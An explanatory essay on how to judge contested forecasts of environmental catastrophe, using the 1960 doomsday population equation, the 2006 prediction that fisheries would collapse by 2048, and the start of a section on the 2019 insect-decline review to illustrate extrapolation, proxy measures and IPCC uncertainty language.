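# How to Judge Forecasts of Environmental Catastrophe When the Science Is Contested or Sparse

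## What a forecast of catastrophe claims and how its uncertainty is stated

A forecast of environmental catastrophe is a statement that some part of the natural world, or the people who depend on it, will suffer a severe loss, usually by a given date. Since 1960 scientists have published well-known forecasts of this kind about the human population, fisheries, insects, glaciers, ice sheets, ocean currents and the ozone layer. Some failed, and some are still in dispute. One, a 1974 warning that aerosol gases would destroy the ozone layer, proved right although other scientists contested it at the time.

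Readers can't yet check a forecast for 2100 against the outcome, but they can check how the date in the headline was derived from existing measurements, and errors can enter at several steps. They also need to judge the date separately from the underlying problem. A forecast of the year fish stocks will run out can be worthless, or miss its year, while the stocks are still in real trouble.

### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

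A forecast is a statement of what will happen, with or without a probability, while a projection is a statement of what would happen if certain assumptions held. For example, "The sea will rise half a metre by 2100" is a forecast. Adding "if emissions follow this path" makes it a projection, which can be sound even if emissions follow another path.

The assumed path is a scenario, which Jones and Young describe as a plausible account of how the future may develop. It rests on a consistent set of assumptions about driving forces such as the rate of technological change. Their description comes from their guidance on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses published climate research.

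Calling a scenario plausible is a much weaker claim than calling it probable. Scenarios usually come without likelihoods, according to *Quantifying Decarbonization Speed Across Climate Scenarios* (2026), and researchers have mostly either concentrated on the few that interested them or treated all of them equally. If a team runs a good model on an extreme scenario and gets a terrible result, nobody can say how probable that result is without first making a case for how probable the scenario is. Much of the dispute over RCP8.5, the highest of the standard emissions scenarios in climate research from about 2011, is about treating what would happen under a scenario as a prediction of what will happen.

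### From the data to the date

Extrapolation means extending a pattern fitted to past data beyond the period or place the data cover. Nearly every forecast that gives a date involves some extrapolation, and the choice of pattern can affect the result more than the data do.

Suppose a quantity stood at 100 when records began and at 60 forty years later. If it loses one unit a year, it reaches zero in year 100. If it instead loses a constant percentage, about 1.3% of what remains each year, it still stands at about 28 in year 100, falls to 10 around year 180, and never quite reaches zero. If the losses are speeding up, starting at about three-quarters of a unit a year and growing slightly each year, it reaches zero in year 80.

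| Year | Straight line | Constant percentage | Accelerating loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 80 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| 40 (today) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 60 | 40 | 46.5 | 32.5 |
| 80 | 20 | 36 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 28 | 0 |

Over the forty years of records, both bent curves stay within about 2.5 units of the straight line, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. Yet of the three, one gives extinction in forty years, one in sixty, and one gives no extinction date.

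Knowing the mechanism can settle which curve to extrapolate. If a company clears the same area of forest every year, the forest shrinks in a straight line. A disease that kills a fixed share of the survivors each year produces a constant percentage decline. Animals that struggle to find mates as their numbers fall may decline faster and faster. There may also be a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a system moves to a different state and does not easily return, and then no smooth curve fitted to the old data will predict what happens. Extrapolation can underestimate the danger as easily as overestimate it.

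The other way to choose between curves is an out-of-sample test, which checks a model against data not used to fit it. By year 60 of the example, the three curves stand at 40, 46.5 and 32.5, so a new survey could tell them apart. A researcher who doesn't want to wait can fit the curves to the first thirty years and test them on the last ten, but this test is weak because the curves hardly differ over those ten years. A close fit to the data used to fit the model is even weaker evidence, since a flexible enough curve will pass near any set of points.

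The numbers in a forecast are often proxies, which researchers measure in place of the quantity of interest. Fish catch, for example, is a proxy for fish abundance, because it is easier to record what comes ashore than to count what is in the sea. But catch also falls when governments tighten quotas, when fuel gets expensive or when boats switch to another species. A proxy is useful only as long as its link to the real quantity holds, so a forecast that runs decades ahead depends on that link holding for decades.

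### What a 95% range covers

If the yearly counts scatter around the straight line by about three units, the slope is somewhat uncertain, and so is the date when the line reaches zero. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for that date from about year 94 to year 107.

A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The 95% describes how often the method would succeed, not the probability that zero will arrive between those particular years.

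The larger problem is that the method assumes a straight-line decline. Forty years of counts with that much scatter would often not be enough to distinguish a straight decline from either of the other two patterns, yet year 80, the date on the accelerating curve, and "never" both lie well outside the interval. The interval covers only statistical uncertainty, the spread in an estimate that comes from limited data when the chosen model is right. It leaves out structural uncertainty, the doubt about whether the chosen model is right, and makes no allowance for a poor proxy. More careful counting would narrow the interval but would not show that the pattern of the last forty years will continue for another sixty. A narrow interval around a distant date may therefore mean only that the model allowed for few sources of error. Critics of a 2023 forecast that the Atlantic's overturning currents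 would collapse around mid-century make this kind of objection to its 95% interval.

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in their *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, warn that experts tend to underestimate structural uncertainty. They also warn that groups drift towards a shared view and grow overconfident in it, and that estimates stay anchored to earlier values more than the evidence justifies. To counter this, they suggest that each author write down a personal estimate of the uncertainty before the group starts talking.

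### The IPCC's two scales

The same note gives IPCC authors two scales, one for likelihood and one for confidence, and readers often confuse them.

A likelihood statement expresses a probability in words. It can describe the chance of a single event or the chance that a quantity falls within a given range, and the estimate may come from statistics, models or a formal survey of experts.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
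|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The bands overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is "likely" as well as "very likely", and a "likely" range may leave up to a third of the probability outside it. "About as likely as not" means a probability near 50%, and authors are not supposed to use it when they don't know the probability. Mastrandrea and colleagues also cite evidence that readers adjust their interpretation of these words to the size of the consequences, which is a problem for forecasts of catastrophe. When authors know enough to give a numerical range, the note recommends using the numbers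 instead.

Confidence is a qualitative judgement of how well founded a finding is. Authors grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two grades into one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". More evidence and more agreement go with higher confidence, but there is no fixed rule for combining the grades, so different teams could reach different levels from the same pair. Evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of high-quality work give consistent results.

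This confidence is different from a statistical confidence interval, and Mastrandrea and colleagues state that it should not be read as a probability. An author team can give low confidence to a result with a narrow 95% interval because no other evidence supports it and other groups get different answers.

A rule about precision links the two scales. Where scientists barely understand the processes, they should describe the evidence and agreement without assigning a confidence level. As knowledge improves, they may give a direction of change, then an order of magnitude, then a range. They should state a probability only when their confidence is high or very high. A forecast that sets a precise date for the collapse of a poorly understood system skips most of these steps.

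The note still encourages authors to report on the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, including unlikely disasters, because risk depends on consequence as well as probability. It also advises them to rate their certainty about causes and effects separately. Scientists may be highly confident that a forest would turn to grassland if rainfall fell by half, but have little idea whether rainfall will fall by half. Alarming forecasts often combine a well-understood effect with an uncertain cause in this way, and confidence in the effect tends to make the cause seem more certain than it is.

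Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both* reports complaints that authors applied the IPCC's confidence and likelihood scales inconsistently in the fifth assessment and that the distinctions between the scales remain unclear. It also notes that the IPCC had not updated the framework since 2010. The current assessment cycle, the seventh, began in 2023 and appears to leave both scales unchanged. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), which a steering committee wrote for a workshop that February and which the panel has not endorsed, still cites the 2010 guidance note as the basis for confidence statements. It suggests supplementing the note with methods from other fields, such as GRADE, which rates a body of evidence on risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. The IPCC's *WGI First Order Draft Mini Guide for the Expert Reviewers* (2026), for the physical-science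 part of the next report, asks reviewers to comment on whether the confidence and likelihood language fits the evidence.

### An established finding and a new paper

Mastrandrea and colleagues allow one exception to this grading. Authors may state a finding as fact where evidence and understanding are overwhelming. The IPCC's sixth assessment states human-caused warming this way. Thermometers on land and at sea show the warming. Laboratory physics shows how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and the chemistry of the air traces the added gas to fossil fuels. The stratosphere, the layer above the weather, has cooled while the air below it has warmed, which extra carbon dioxide would cause but a brighter sun would not. If one of these lines of evidence turned out to be faulty, the others would still support the finding.

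A new paper usually has one line of evidence, and if that fails, its claim has no other support. Typically only a few referees check it before publication. IPCC reports are checked far more extensively. According to *Introduction to IPCC processes* (Ürge-Vorsatz, 2026), each of the three main volumes of the sixth assessment had between 234 and 278 authors and received at least 59,000 review comments. The authors drew on more than 14,000 papers for one volume and more than 34,000 for another. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. The authors must answer every comment, and the IPCC publishes the comments and answers. Governments then approve the summary line by line. This last step is more a negotiation over wording than a test of the science, so the underlying chapters are a better guide to the evidence.

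An assessment report also takes three to four years to produce, and the climate literature roughly doubles every five to six. The IPCC workshop paper acknowledges that authors can no longer assess all the primary studies one by one. A paper published after the last assessment may be right, and its absence from the assessment is no evidence against it. The 1974 ozone warning also began as a single new paper. But the certainty of an established finding does not extend to a new paper's related claim. For example, it is settled that people are warming the planet, while whether warming will destroy a particular glacier by a particular year is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

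### Six questions for any forecast

These distinctions boil down to six questions, which apply as well to a forecast from 1960 as to one from 2024.

1. What exactly does the forecast claim will happen, and by when? "Collapse" may mean disappearance or a fall below some chosen level. A forecast without a date or a threshold can never fail, and one with an "if" in it is a projection.
2. What did the researchers measure, over how many years and in which places? If they used a proxy, what else could have moved it?
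3. What carries the data to the date? It may be a fitted curve, a physical model, an emissions scenario or some chain of all of them, and each link needs a reason to hold for the whole period.
4. What does the stated range leave out? Usually this means other models, other scenarios and errors in the data.
5. Who has checked it? Independent groups with their own data and methods count for more than repeated citations of the original paper, and a successful out-of-sample test counts for more than a good fit.
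6. What do the assessments conclude, and did they appear before or after the paper? A forecast that contradicts several independent lines of evidence needs much stronger support than one that merely goes further than they do.

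## The 1960 forecast of infinite human population in 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) forecast in *Doomsday* that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They fitted a curve to two thousand years of population estimates and extended it forward. All three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, and their article appeared in the journal *Science*. The population in 2026 is about 8.3 billion, according to the United Nations figures in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

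Nobody disputes that the forecast failed. It is worth examining because anyone can recompute it from the published formula and constants, and because the formula did well for more than thirty years before it went wrong.

### A growth rate that rises with numbers

A population that grows by a fixed percentage each year doubles at regular intervals and never reaches infinity. Most species can't sustain even that growth, because crowding slows it. Von Foerster and colleagues mention fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes, whose numbers climb and then level off.

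They proposed that people are different because people communicate. A larger population can pool its efforts against nature and support itself better, so its percentage growth rate might rise with its size. They wrote the growth rate, a, as

a = a₀ × N^(1/k)

where N is the number of people and a₀ and k are constants that they estimated from the data. If k equals 1, doubling the population doubles its percentage growth rate, and the number of people added each year goes up with the square of the population.

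Under that rule, 1/N falls by the same amount every year, so it reaches zero on a definite date. So does land per person, which is the land area divided by N. With the paper's constants, each person had about five hectares in 1960, shrinking by about 0.07 hectares a year, which would leave none after 66 years. A day before the end, there would be about 62 trillion people with about two square metres each. The paper argued that technology would keep everyone fed, and that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would "be squeezed to death."

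The doublings also speed up. Each one takes about half the time left, so infinitely many fit in before the date. (The paper gives the fraction as 0.445, but its own equations yield 0.50.)

Later writers proposed a mechanism. In *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*, Korotayev describes a feedback in which more people means more inventors, whose technology lets the land support more people. This is plausible for the long period when food limited population. An obvious objection is that Tasmania, Hawaii and Central Asia were hardly one communicating society in the year 1000. Korotayev replies that most of the world's people already lived within a single connected system by the end of the first millennium BCE. Even if he is right, the feedback gives no reason for the growth rate to keep rising once well-fed people can choose to have fewer children.

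### The constants and the margin

The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, dating from the time of Christ to the 1950s, out of encyclopaedias, almanacs, a United Nations bulletin and similar sources. They dropped any that seemed to be copied from one another and fitted the curve by least squares, the standard method of minimising the squared gaps between curve and data. For a year t, the result was

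N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with a margin of 5.5 years either way on the date, and a typical gap of about 7% between the curve and the estimates.

That 7% measures agreement with the figures available in 1960. Nobody counted the world's population in AD 1, and most later reconstructions put it between 170 and 300 million. The formula gives about 95 million.

The margin runs from mid-2021 to mid-2032, so technically it has not expired. But even with the date moved to 2032, the forecast would put today's population above 30 billion. The paper gives no probability for the margin, which covers only statistical uncertainty and does not allow for the growth rate no longer rising with population.

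Von Foerster and colleagues defended the extrapolation by pointing out that their data covered nearly two thousand years and that the forecast went only 4% beyond the last observation. They added that Napoleon could have used the same method to predict the date to within 30 years, and Charlemagne to within 300.

The formula's growth rate was 1.4% a year in 1958. To reach an infinite population in 2026, it has to pass 5% around 2007 and 10% around 2017. If every woman of childbearing age, about a quarter of humanity, had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow by about 25% a year. The formula exceeds that rate in late 2022, so the last few years of the forecast were biologically impossible, whatever happened to food or space.

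The paper playfully extrapolates the curve backwards, which puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. It acknowledges that its assumption about communication fails that far back.

### Thirty years of good results

The table compares the formula with the United Nations' 2024 estimates, in billions of people at mid-year. For comparison, the middle column shows the UN figure for 1960 growing at a constant 1.9% a year, the average rate in the 1950s.

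| Year | 1960 formula | Steady 1.9% growth | UN estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 1985 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| 1995 | 5.9 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 2005 | 8.6 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| 2015 | 16.1 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| 2025 | 131 | 10.2 | 8.2 |

For decades the formula underestimated the world's population. Stuart Umpleby's list *Papers on World Population* includes two checks published in *Science*, James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). By modern figures, the population was 12% above the formula's prediction in 1975 and 8% above it in 1985. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* finds it still above the prediction in 1994, halfway between publication and doomsday, though by the latest UN figures the two were about level. By 2025 the formula's prediction was sixteen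 times too high.

These were real but weak out-of-sample tests. Steady growth at 1.9% did better on them, although it had the advantage of starting from the right level in 1960. Its figure for 2025 is about a quarter too high, an ordinary error for a 65-year extrapolation, and it never reaches infinity. The 1960 formula rose above the steady-growth curve only in the mid-1990s, so earlier totals were little evidence for the runaway growth that distinguished it.

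A better test was available much earlier, because the forecast depended on the growth rate rising with population, and the growth rate can be checked directly. It peaked at over 2% a year in 1963, three years after the article appeared, and had fallen below 1% by 2020, according to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. The population more than doubled over that period, so growth should have sped up if the forecast's assumption were right.

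The totals seemed to support the forecast because the population grew faster in the 1950s and 1960s than the formula implied, and the resulting lead took about two decades to disappear. When Umpleby wrote in 1987, the population was still ahead of the forecast, but the lead was shrinking because the real growth rate was about 1.8% a year and the formula implied 2.5%.

This also helps explain why people date the failure differently. Korotayev says the pattern held until the 1970s, when growth rates were diverging from the formula. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the historian Alan MacEachern, who says it first faltered around 1993, when the actual and predicted population totals crossed.

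The close fit and thirty years of good totals showed that the curve described population size up to the 1990s. They did not show that growth would keep accelerating, which the forecast of infinite population required. In another example from Korotayev, a similar curve fitted to estimates of world economic output from AD 1 to 1973 accounts for 99.86% of the variation but makes output infinite on Saturday 23 July 2005.

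Willms added the population data since 1960, found that they no longer supported the model, and proposed replacing it with equations that have five adjustable constants and level off at a maximum population. But with that many constants, a good fit to the data would be little reason to trust the maximum.

### Projection or forecast

In March 1961, *Science* printed several objections to the forecast, including those of Robertson, Bond and colleagues (1961) in *Doomsday*, with a reply from the forecast's authors. A second exchange, with the demographer Ansley Coale, followed in June. Demographers and natural scientists continued to disagree for decades. Demographers worked from births and deaths and assumed that growth would stabilise, while natural scientists emphasised people's ability to communicate and enlarge their resources, and saw a system in runaway growth.

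The demographers were right about the direction, although for a long time the totals seemed to support their opponents. Their method also had a practical advantage, because tracking births and deaths separately lets a forecaster see a fall in the birth rate when it happens, while a curve fitted to two millennia of totals barely moves until the fall has gone on for decades.

In April 1962 von Foerster and his co-authors published "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies" in the same journal. By that distinction, their 1960 article is a projection, because its subtitle predicts an infinite population only if past growth continues. The missed date therefore does not refute it. Demographers also call their own figures projections, so anyone who uses them as forecasts takes on the risk of being wrong.

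But the text also includes the unconditional sentence "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", and some readers took the date at face value. In 1961 the physicist Keay, writing for a New Zealand newspaper in *Future Of The Human Race*, passed on the forecast as standing room only "before very long". Fowler (1983), in *Binary Population Growth Processes*, still treated growth in proportion to the square of population as an empirical finding, twenty years after the growth rate had peaked.

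### How far the date was a joke

The choice of day was more or less a joke. The fitted value of 2026.87, rounded to two decimal places, covers roughly November 12 to 16. One of those days, Friday the 13th, was also von Foerster's birthday, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that this was why the authors chose it. The forecast's error margin was eleven years wide, or about four thousand days.

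Time magazine reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe population would become infinite and was using the equation to draw attention to the trouble that accelerating growth would bring. Rocha, who discussed the article with von Foerster, recalls the same intention in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). Rocha also reads the article as an argument that past data cannot predict a system that regulates itself. That reading is harder to reconcile with the article's text, which expresses "considerable confidence" that technology will keep pace for at least three more generations because it has done so for a hundred.

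The serious part was a proposal. The authors wanted a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady, and they calculated that this meant cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time, or a little over two children per family. They expected this to be extraordinarily difficult, and the measures they listed included heavy taxes on larger families. (*Time* noted that von Foerster had three children.)

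The birth rate has since fallen by about that much, to roughly half its 1960 level, as Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. Cohen objects that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is true of the equation, which has no term for such a choice. It is less fair to the 1960 article, whose last section is almost entirely about that choice, though von Foerster and his coauthors expected that governments would have to push people to make it.

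By 2026, demographers in dozens of countries were concerned about too few births rather than too many people, according to DeGeurin (2026) in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly. That is also a projection, and its figure for 2100 is 700 million lower than the one the UN gave a decade earlier.

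## The 2006 forecast that seafood stocks would collapse by 2048

In November 2006 a group of ecologists and economists projected that every existing fishery would collapse by 2048. Like the doomsday equation, which extended a curve fitted to population totals, their forecast extended a curve fitted to fish catches. It also used those catches as a proxy for the size of fish stocks, and critics challenged both the curve and the proxy.

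### How the paper reached 2048

*Impacts of Biodiversity Loss on Ocean Ecosystem Services* (Worm, Barbier and colleagues, 2006) examined how the loss of marine species affects people. Its lead author, Boris Worm, is a marine ecologist at Dalhousie University in Canada. According to the press release, *Accelerating Loss of Ocean Species Threatens Human Well-Being* (Connors, 2006), the team combined 32 controlled experiments, studies of 48 protected areas, histories of 12 coastal regions going back a thousand years, and global catch records from 1950 to 2003, compiled by the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The main conclusion was that marine ecosystems with fewer species are less productive and less stable. The 2048 date came from the catch records alone.

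The authors treated a fishery (roughly, one species in one region) as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of the highest on record. By that definition 29% of fisheries were in a collapsed state in 2003. They then fitted a curve to the yearly shares:

y = 0.0168 × x^1.8992

Here y is the percentage of fisheries collapsed and x is the number of years since 1950. The first year in which y exceeds 100 is 2048.

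Because the exponent is close to 2, the curve keeps getting steeper. It rises by about 1.1 percentage points a year in 2003 and by 2.0 in 2048, so the forecast assumes that the number of collapsed fisheries will be growing nearly twice as fast by the end. It also extends a 54-year record by another 45 years. The formula has no upper limit and gives 127% for 2060. Such a curve may describe the first third of a decline well enough, but the last remaining fisheries would presumably be the best managed or the hardest to overfish, and there is no reason to expect them to collapse faster than the rest.

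Critics made this kind of objection twice in *Science* in 2007, both times in a *Comment on "Impacts of Biodiversity Loss on Ocean Ecosystem Services"*. Jaenike (2007) fitted a straight line to the last 40 years of the same data and got an excellent fit, with total collapse in 2114. Hölker, Beare and colleagues (2007) argued that the 2006 paper had improperly extrapolated beyond its observations, and that its data on marine reserves and closed fishing grounds did not represent the world's fisheries.

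In their *Response to Comments on "Impacts of Biodiversity Loss on Ocean Ecosystem Services"* (2007), Worm, Barbier and colleagues conceded that projections are inherently uncertain, but said this one could serve as a benchmark for judging conservation efforts. That is a reasonable use for a projection, but this one isn't a very good benchmark, because choosing a different curve moves the projected date by 66 years.

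### From a parenthesis to the headlines

The paper gave the year in parentheses, as the point where the fitted curve reached 100%. Its press releases gave the result far more prominence. The Virginia Institute of Marine Science, where one of the authors worked, put the collapse of all currently fished seafood before 2050 in the subheading of its release, *Accelerating species loss threatens human well-being* (2006). Connors's release included the condition that current trends continue and defined collapse as "90 percent depletion". Readers could easily take that wording to describe fish in the sea, but the paper had measured fish brought ashore.

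Worm went from predicting collapse to predicting disappearance when he told Ledford (2006), in *Sayonara, sushi*, that people would probably lose their favourite seafood, whatever it was. But a collapsed fishery in the paper's sense can still land up to a tenth of its record catch, which for a large fishery is thousands of tonnes a year. Within three weeks, 187 media outlets had covered the study, according to Dalhousie University's *Worldwide exposure* (2006), and it had reached *Saturday Night Live*.

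The emphasis on the projection was deliberate. The *Seattle Times*, as quoted by IPBiz (2006), reported that Worm had accidentally sent it a note meant for colleagues, which said the projection could act as a "news hook to get people's attention". Asked about the note, Worm said the projection was accurate. Wanting attention for a result doesn't make it wrong, but it helps explain why a minor part of a long paper became the only part most people heard about.

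### Catch as a proxy for fish

Ray Hilborn, a fisheries scientist at the University of Washington, called the forecast "alarmist and unfounded" within a week, in *Dispelling fears of a global fisheries crisis* (2006). He complained to Worm on WBUR's radio programme *The Future of Fish* (2006) that the paper left out the success stories.

The most concrete case against using catches to judge the size of fish stocks came from three officials of the US National Marine Fisheries Service, Murawski, Methot and Tromble (2007), in *Biodiversity Loss in the Ocean*. Fishing boats took 150,362 tons of haddock from Georges Bank, off New England, in 1965, the highest catch on record. In 2003 they took 12,576 tons, or 8% of that, so the fishery counted as collapsed under the 2006 paper's definition. Yet the official estimate of the spawning stock (the total weight of fish old enough to breed) was 91% of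 its 1965 level. Boats caught few haddock in 2003 largely because regulators had closed half the fishing grounds in 1994 and were letting the stock rebuild.

Worm and his co-authors responded with the full haddock record, in which catch and spawning stock had a correlation of 0.90 from 1963 to 2004. By their count, the catch was in collapse from 1970 to 1977 and from 1983 to 2003, and the stock from 1970 to 1977 and from 1982 to 1997. The catch data therefore showed both collapses, but showed the second recovery six years late.

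That defence of the proxy is good for the past but weaker for the future, because the delay appears when managers act. If countries tighten their quotas, catches fall first, and a measure based on catch records a collapse while the fish are coming back. In December 2006, Congress passed a law that required an end to overfishing in US-managed waters by 2010 and yearly catch limits on hundreds of stocks. Under the 2006 definition, such a law could at first make American fisheries look worse.

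The authors also replied that their study was about what the sea supplies to people, for which catch is the right measure. This is fair, but it doesn't fit well with telling the public that the fish will run out. They added that good estimates of abundance exist for only a minority of the world's stocks. Even in the United States, half of the 903 species under management had no assessment, and only 3 of the 74 species rated overfished had recovered. They noted that their critics had offered one encouraging stock and no global reanalysis.

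Murawski and colleagues parodied the 2048 forecast by extrapolating from the share of US stocks rated overfished, which had dropped from 28% in 2004 to 26% in 2005. At that rate, the share would reach zero in 2018. They called their own projection meaningless to imply that the 2048 forecast was too.

### Crossing the line by chance

In a letter printed with theirs, Hilborn pointed out that many fish populations swing widely for natural reasons, so a longer record is more likely to include a low year that falls below a tenth of the highest one.

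Suppose 100 fisheries are never overfished. Each lands 9,000 tonnes in an ordinary year, but about once a century, at random, conditions are perfect and it lands 100,000. After a fishery's first bumper year, every ordinary year counts as a "collapse", because the catch is less than a tenth of its highest catch. On average, 9 of the 100 would count as collapsed after 10 years of records, 21 after 25 years, and 41 after 54 years, the length of the record from 1950 to 2003. By 2048 the number would be 62, even though fish would be as plentiful as at the start.

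Real fisheries are mostly less erratic than this, but the bias is always in the same direction. The share of collapsed fisheries has to start near zero, since no catch can have fallen from a peak that hasn't happened yet. The 2006 paper also reported that 65% of fisheries had been below the line at some time by 2003, more than twice the share below it in that year. So over half of the "collapsed" fisheries had climbed back above it, some through better management and some perhaps because they had just had a few bad years.

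Worm, Barbier and colleagues replied that random processes could not explain the global trend, and that it was consistent with declining abundance. The example gives them some support, because its collapsed share rises quickly and then slows, while the share in the real data was speeding up. Chance probably inflated the 29% without producing the whole rise.

### What the opponents found together

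Worm and Hilborn met on a radio call-in show and found that they were "actually not that far apart," as Worm put it in Dalhousie University's *Détente on the ocean leads to new hope for fisheries* (2009). They spent two years on a joint study with 19 co-authors, published as *Rebuilding Global Fisheries* (2009).

Its most important difference from the 2006 paper was the data. The team collected stock assessments, which estimate the weight of fish in the water from surveys, catches and the ages of the fish. For the 166 stocks with current figures, the team compared each stock's size with the size that would give its maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch it can sustain year after year.

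| State of the 166 assessed stocks | Share |
|---|---|
| At or above the target size | 37% |
| Below it, with fishing light enough to allow recovery | 28% |
| Below it, with overfishing continuing | 35% |

The study also redefined a collapsed stock as one below 10% of its estimated unfished size, which removes the quota problem and most of the bumper-year problem. By that definition, 14% of assessed stocks were collapsed in 2007, about half the share that the catch records had given for 2003, though the comparison is rough because the samples differ. FAO's figures for 2007, which the study cites, also suggest a lower share, with 19% of stocks overexploited and 9% depleted or recovering from depletion. In 2007 Worm and co-authors had defended the catch curve by showing that it roughly matched FAO's total for all of these categories, but only the depleted and recovering stocks resemble collapsed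 ones.

The results did not fully support either side. The share of collapsed stocks was still rising, and it ranged from very low in the eastern Bering Sea to more than 60% in eastern Canada. Trawl surveys in 19 ecosystems showed that the total weight of fish and other animals had fallen by 32%, and that of large bottom-dwelling fish by 56%. But the fraction of fish caught each year had recently dropped in 5 of the 10 ecosystems the team examined closely, and in 7 of the 10 it was at or below the rate that would give the largest total catch.

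A model in the study helps explain why the two camps had disagreed. In a simulated Georges Bank community, boats could remove from 25% to 60% of the available fish each year and still get at least 90% of the maximum catch, but almost half the species collapsed at 60%, while few did at 25%. At the high end of that range, a fisheries scientist looking at the total catch would see little wrong, and an ecologist counting species would see a disaster. The joint paper recommended treating the fishing rate that gives maximum sustainable yield as an upper limit instead of a target, which reduces the catch only slightly and spares many species.

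The 2009 paper gave no year for a global collapse, but it acknowledged a serious gap in its coverage. Stock assessments come mostly from valuable, closely managed fisheries in rich countries, and the ecosystems in the study supplied less than a quarter of the world's catch. Ana Parma, a co-author, told Neeley (2009), in *Scientists Document Prospects for Recovery of Fisheries, Call for More Global Action*, that earlier evaluations had used catch records "for lack of a better alternative." Catch records were still the best data available for much of the developing world.

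### The record since

Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Fisheries in 2048*, a page from Hilborn's own university, says that no scientist would now support the 2048 projection. It cites a 2020 update of the stock data, which found fish populations generally healthy or increasing. Like the 2009 study, the update left out unassessed stocks.

FAO's figures are broader and less encouraging. In its 2026 report on the state of world fisheries, FAO classifies 62.4% of stocks as being at sustainable levels and 37.6% as overfished (Mongabay, *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par*, 2026). In 1974, about 10% were overfished.

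FAO has also changed how it counts. It used to track about 500 stocks and now tracks 2,665, mainly because it has split up populations it once grouped together. European hake in the Mediterranean, for example, was one stock and is now twelve. Each stock counts equally in the headline percentage whatever its size, so splitting stocks can change the percentage even when the fish populations stay the same.

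This makes short-term comparisons tricky. The 2024 report, which used the old method, put the figure at 62.3%. The Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies seafood, describes the new figure as a fall from 64.5% in that report (MSC, 2026), but 64.5% comes from FAO's separate review of June 2025, as Xinhua's *Over one third of global marine fish stocks still overfished* (2025) shows. The fall of about two points since the 2025 review is the fairer comparison, because that review already covered 2,570 stocks, according to UN News (2025).

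The sustainable share is higher when measured by volume, because large and valuable stocks tend to get the most careful management. Sustainably fished stocks supplied 72.6% of the landings that FAO assessed for 2023. Tuna is the clearest example, with 87% of stocks and 99.3% of landings sustainable in 2021, according to JIRCAS, a Japanese agricultural research centre.

These numbers allow an early check on the 2006 curve, whose formula gives 58% of fisheries collapsed in 2023. If catch tracked abundance as closely as the authors maintained, nearly all of those should also be on FAO's overfished list, which includes many stocks that are much less depleted. But only 37.6% of assessed stocks are on that list. Even a straight line from 29% in 2003 to 100% in 2114, Jaenike's date, would have reached about 42% by 2023. FAO's assessments cover only about 70% of the world's fisheries, and the rest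 may well be in worse condition. But even if all of the rest were overfished, the total would be about 56%, still below the curve.

The world's wild catch was 92 million tonnes in 2024 and has stayed between 86 and 94 million since the late 1980s. That is weak reassurance, because catch is no better a measure of fish stocks when it is steady than when it falls, and boats can keep the total steady by moving to new species and waters as old ones are depleted.

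The regional figures are more informative. In the Northeast Pacific 89.3% of stocks are at sustainable levels, compared with 45.7% in the Mediterranean and Black Sea. Manuel Barange, who directs FAO's fisheries division, told Mongabay that the biggest problem is insufficient management, ahead of illegal fishing. If so, a stock's future depends heavily on who manages it and how, including whether warnings like the 2006 forecast prompt them to act, and the number of years since 1950 is a poor predictor of it.

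## The 2019 forecast that insects could vanish within a century

Governments have recorded fish catches around the world since 1950, but nobody keeps comparable records for insects. The two scientists who forecast a global collapse of insects in 2019 therefore had to work from scattered local surveys, and most of the dispute has been about how they chose and combined those surveys.

In *Worldwide decline of the entomofauna*, Sánchez-Bayo and Wyckhuys reviewed 73 reports of long-term changes in insect populations. They estimated that 41% of insect species were declining, about a third were threatened with extinction, and the total weight of the world's insects was falling by 2.5% a year. Carrington (2019) wrote in the *Guardian* article *Plummeting insect numbers 'threaten collapse of nature'* that insects could vanish within a century at this rate.

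### What the authors predicted

Versions of the forecast differed in how many species were threatened and how soon. The review's abstract says that the rates of decline "may lead to the extinction of 40%" of insect species over the next few decades. Its conclusion says that all insects will "go down the path of extinction" within decades unless farming changes. The press release from the University of Sydney (2019), where Francisco Sánchez-Bayo was an honorary associate, described a catastrophic threat to 40% of species over the next 100 years. Carrington's article said that all insects could vanish within a century.

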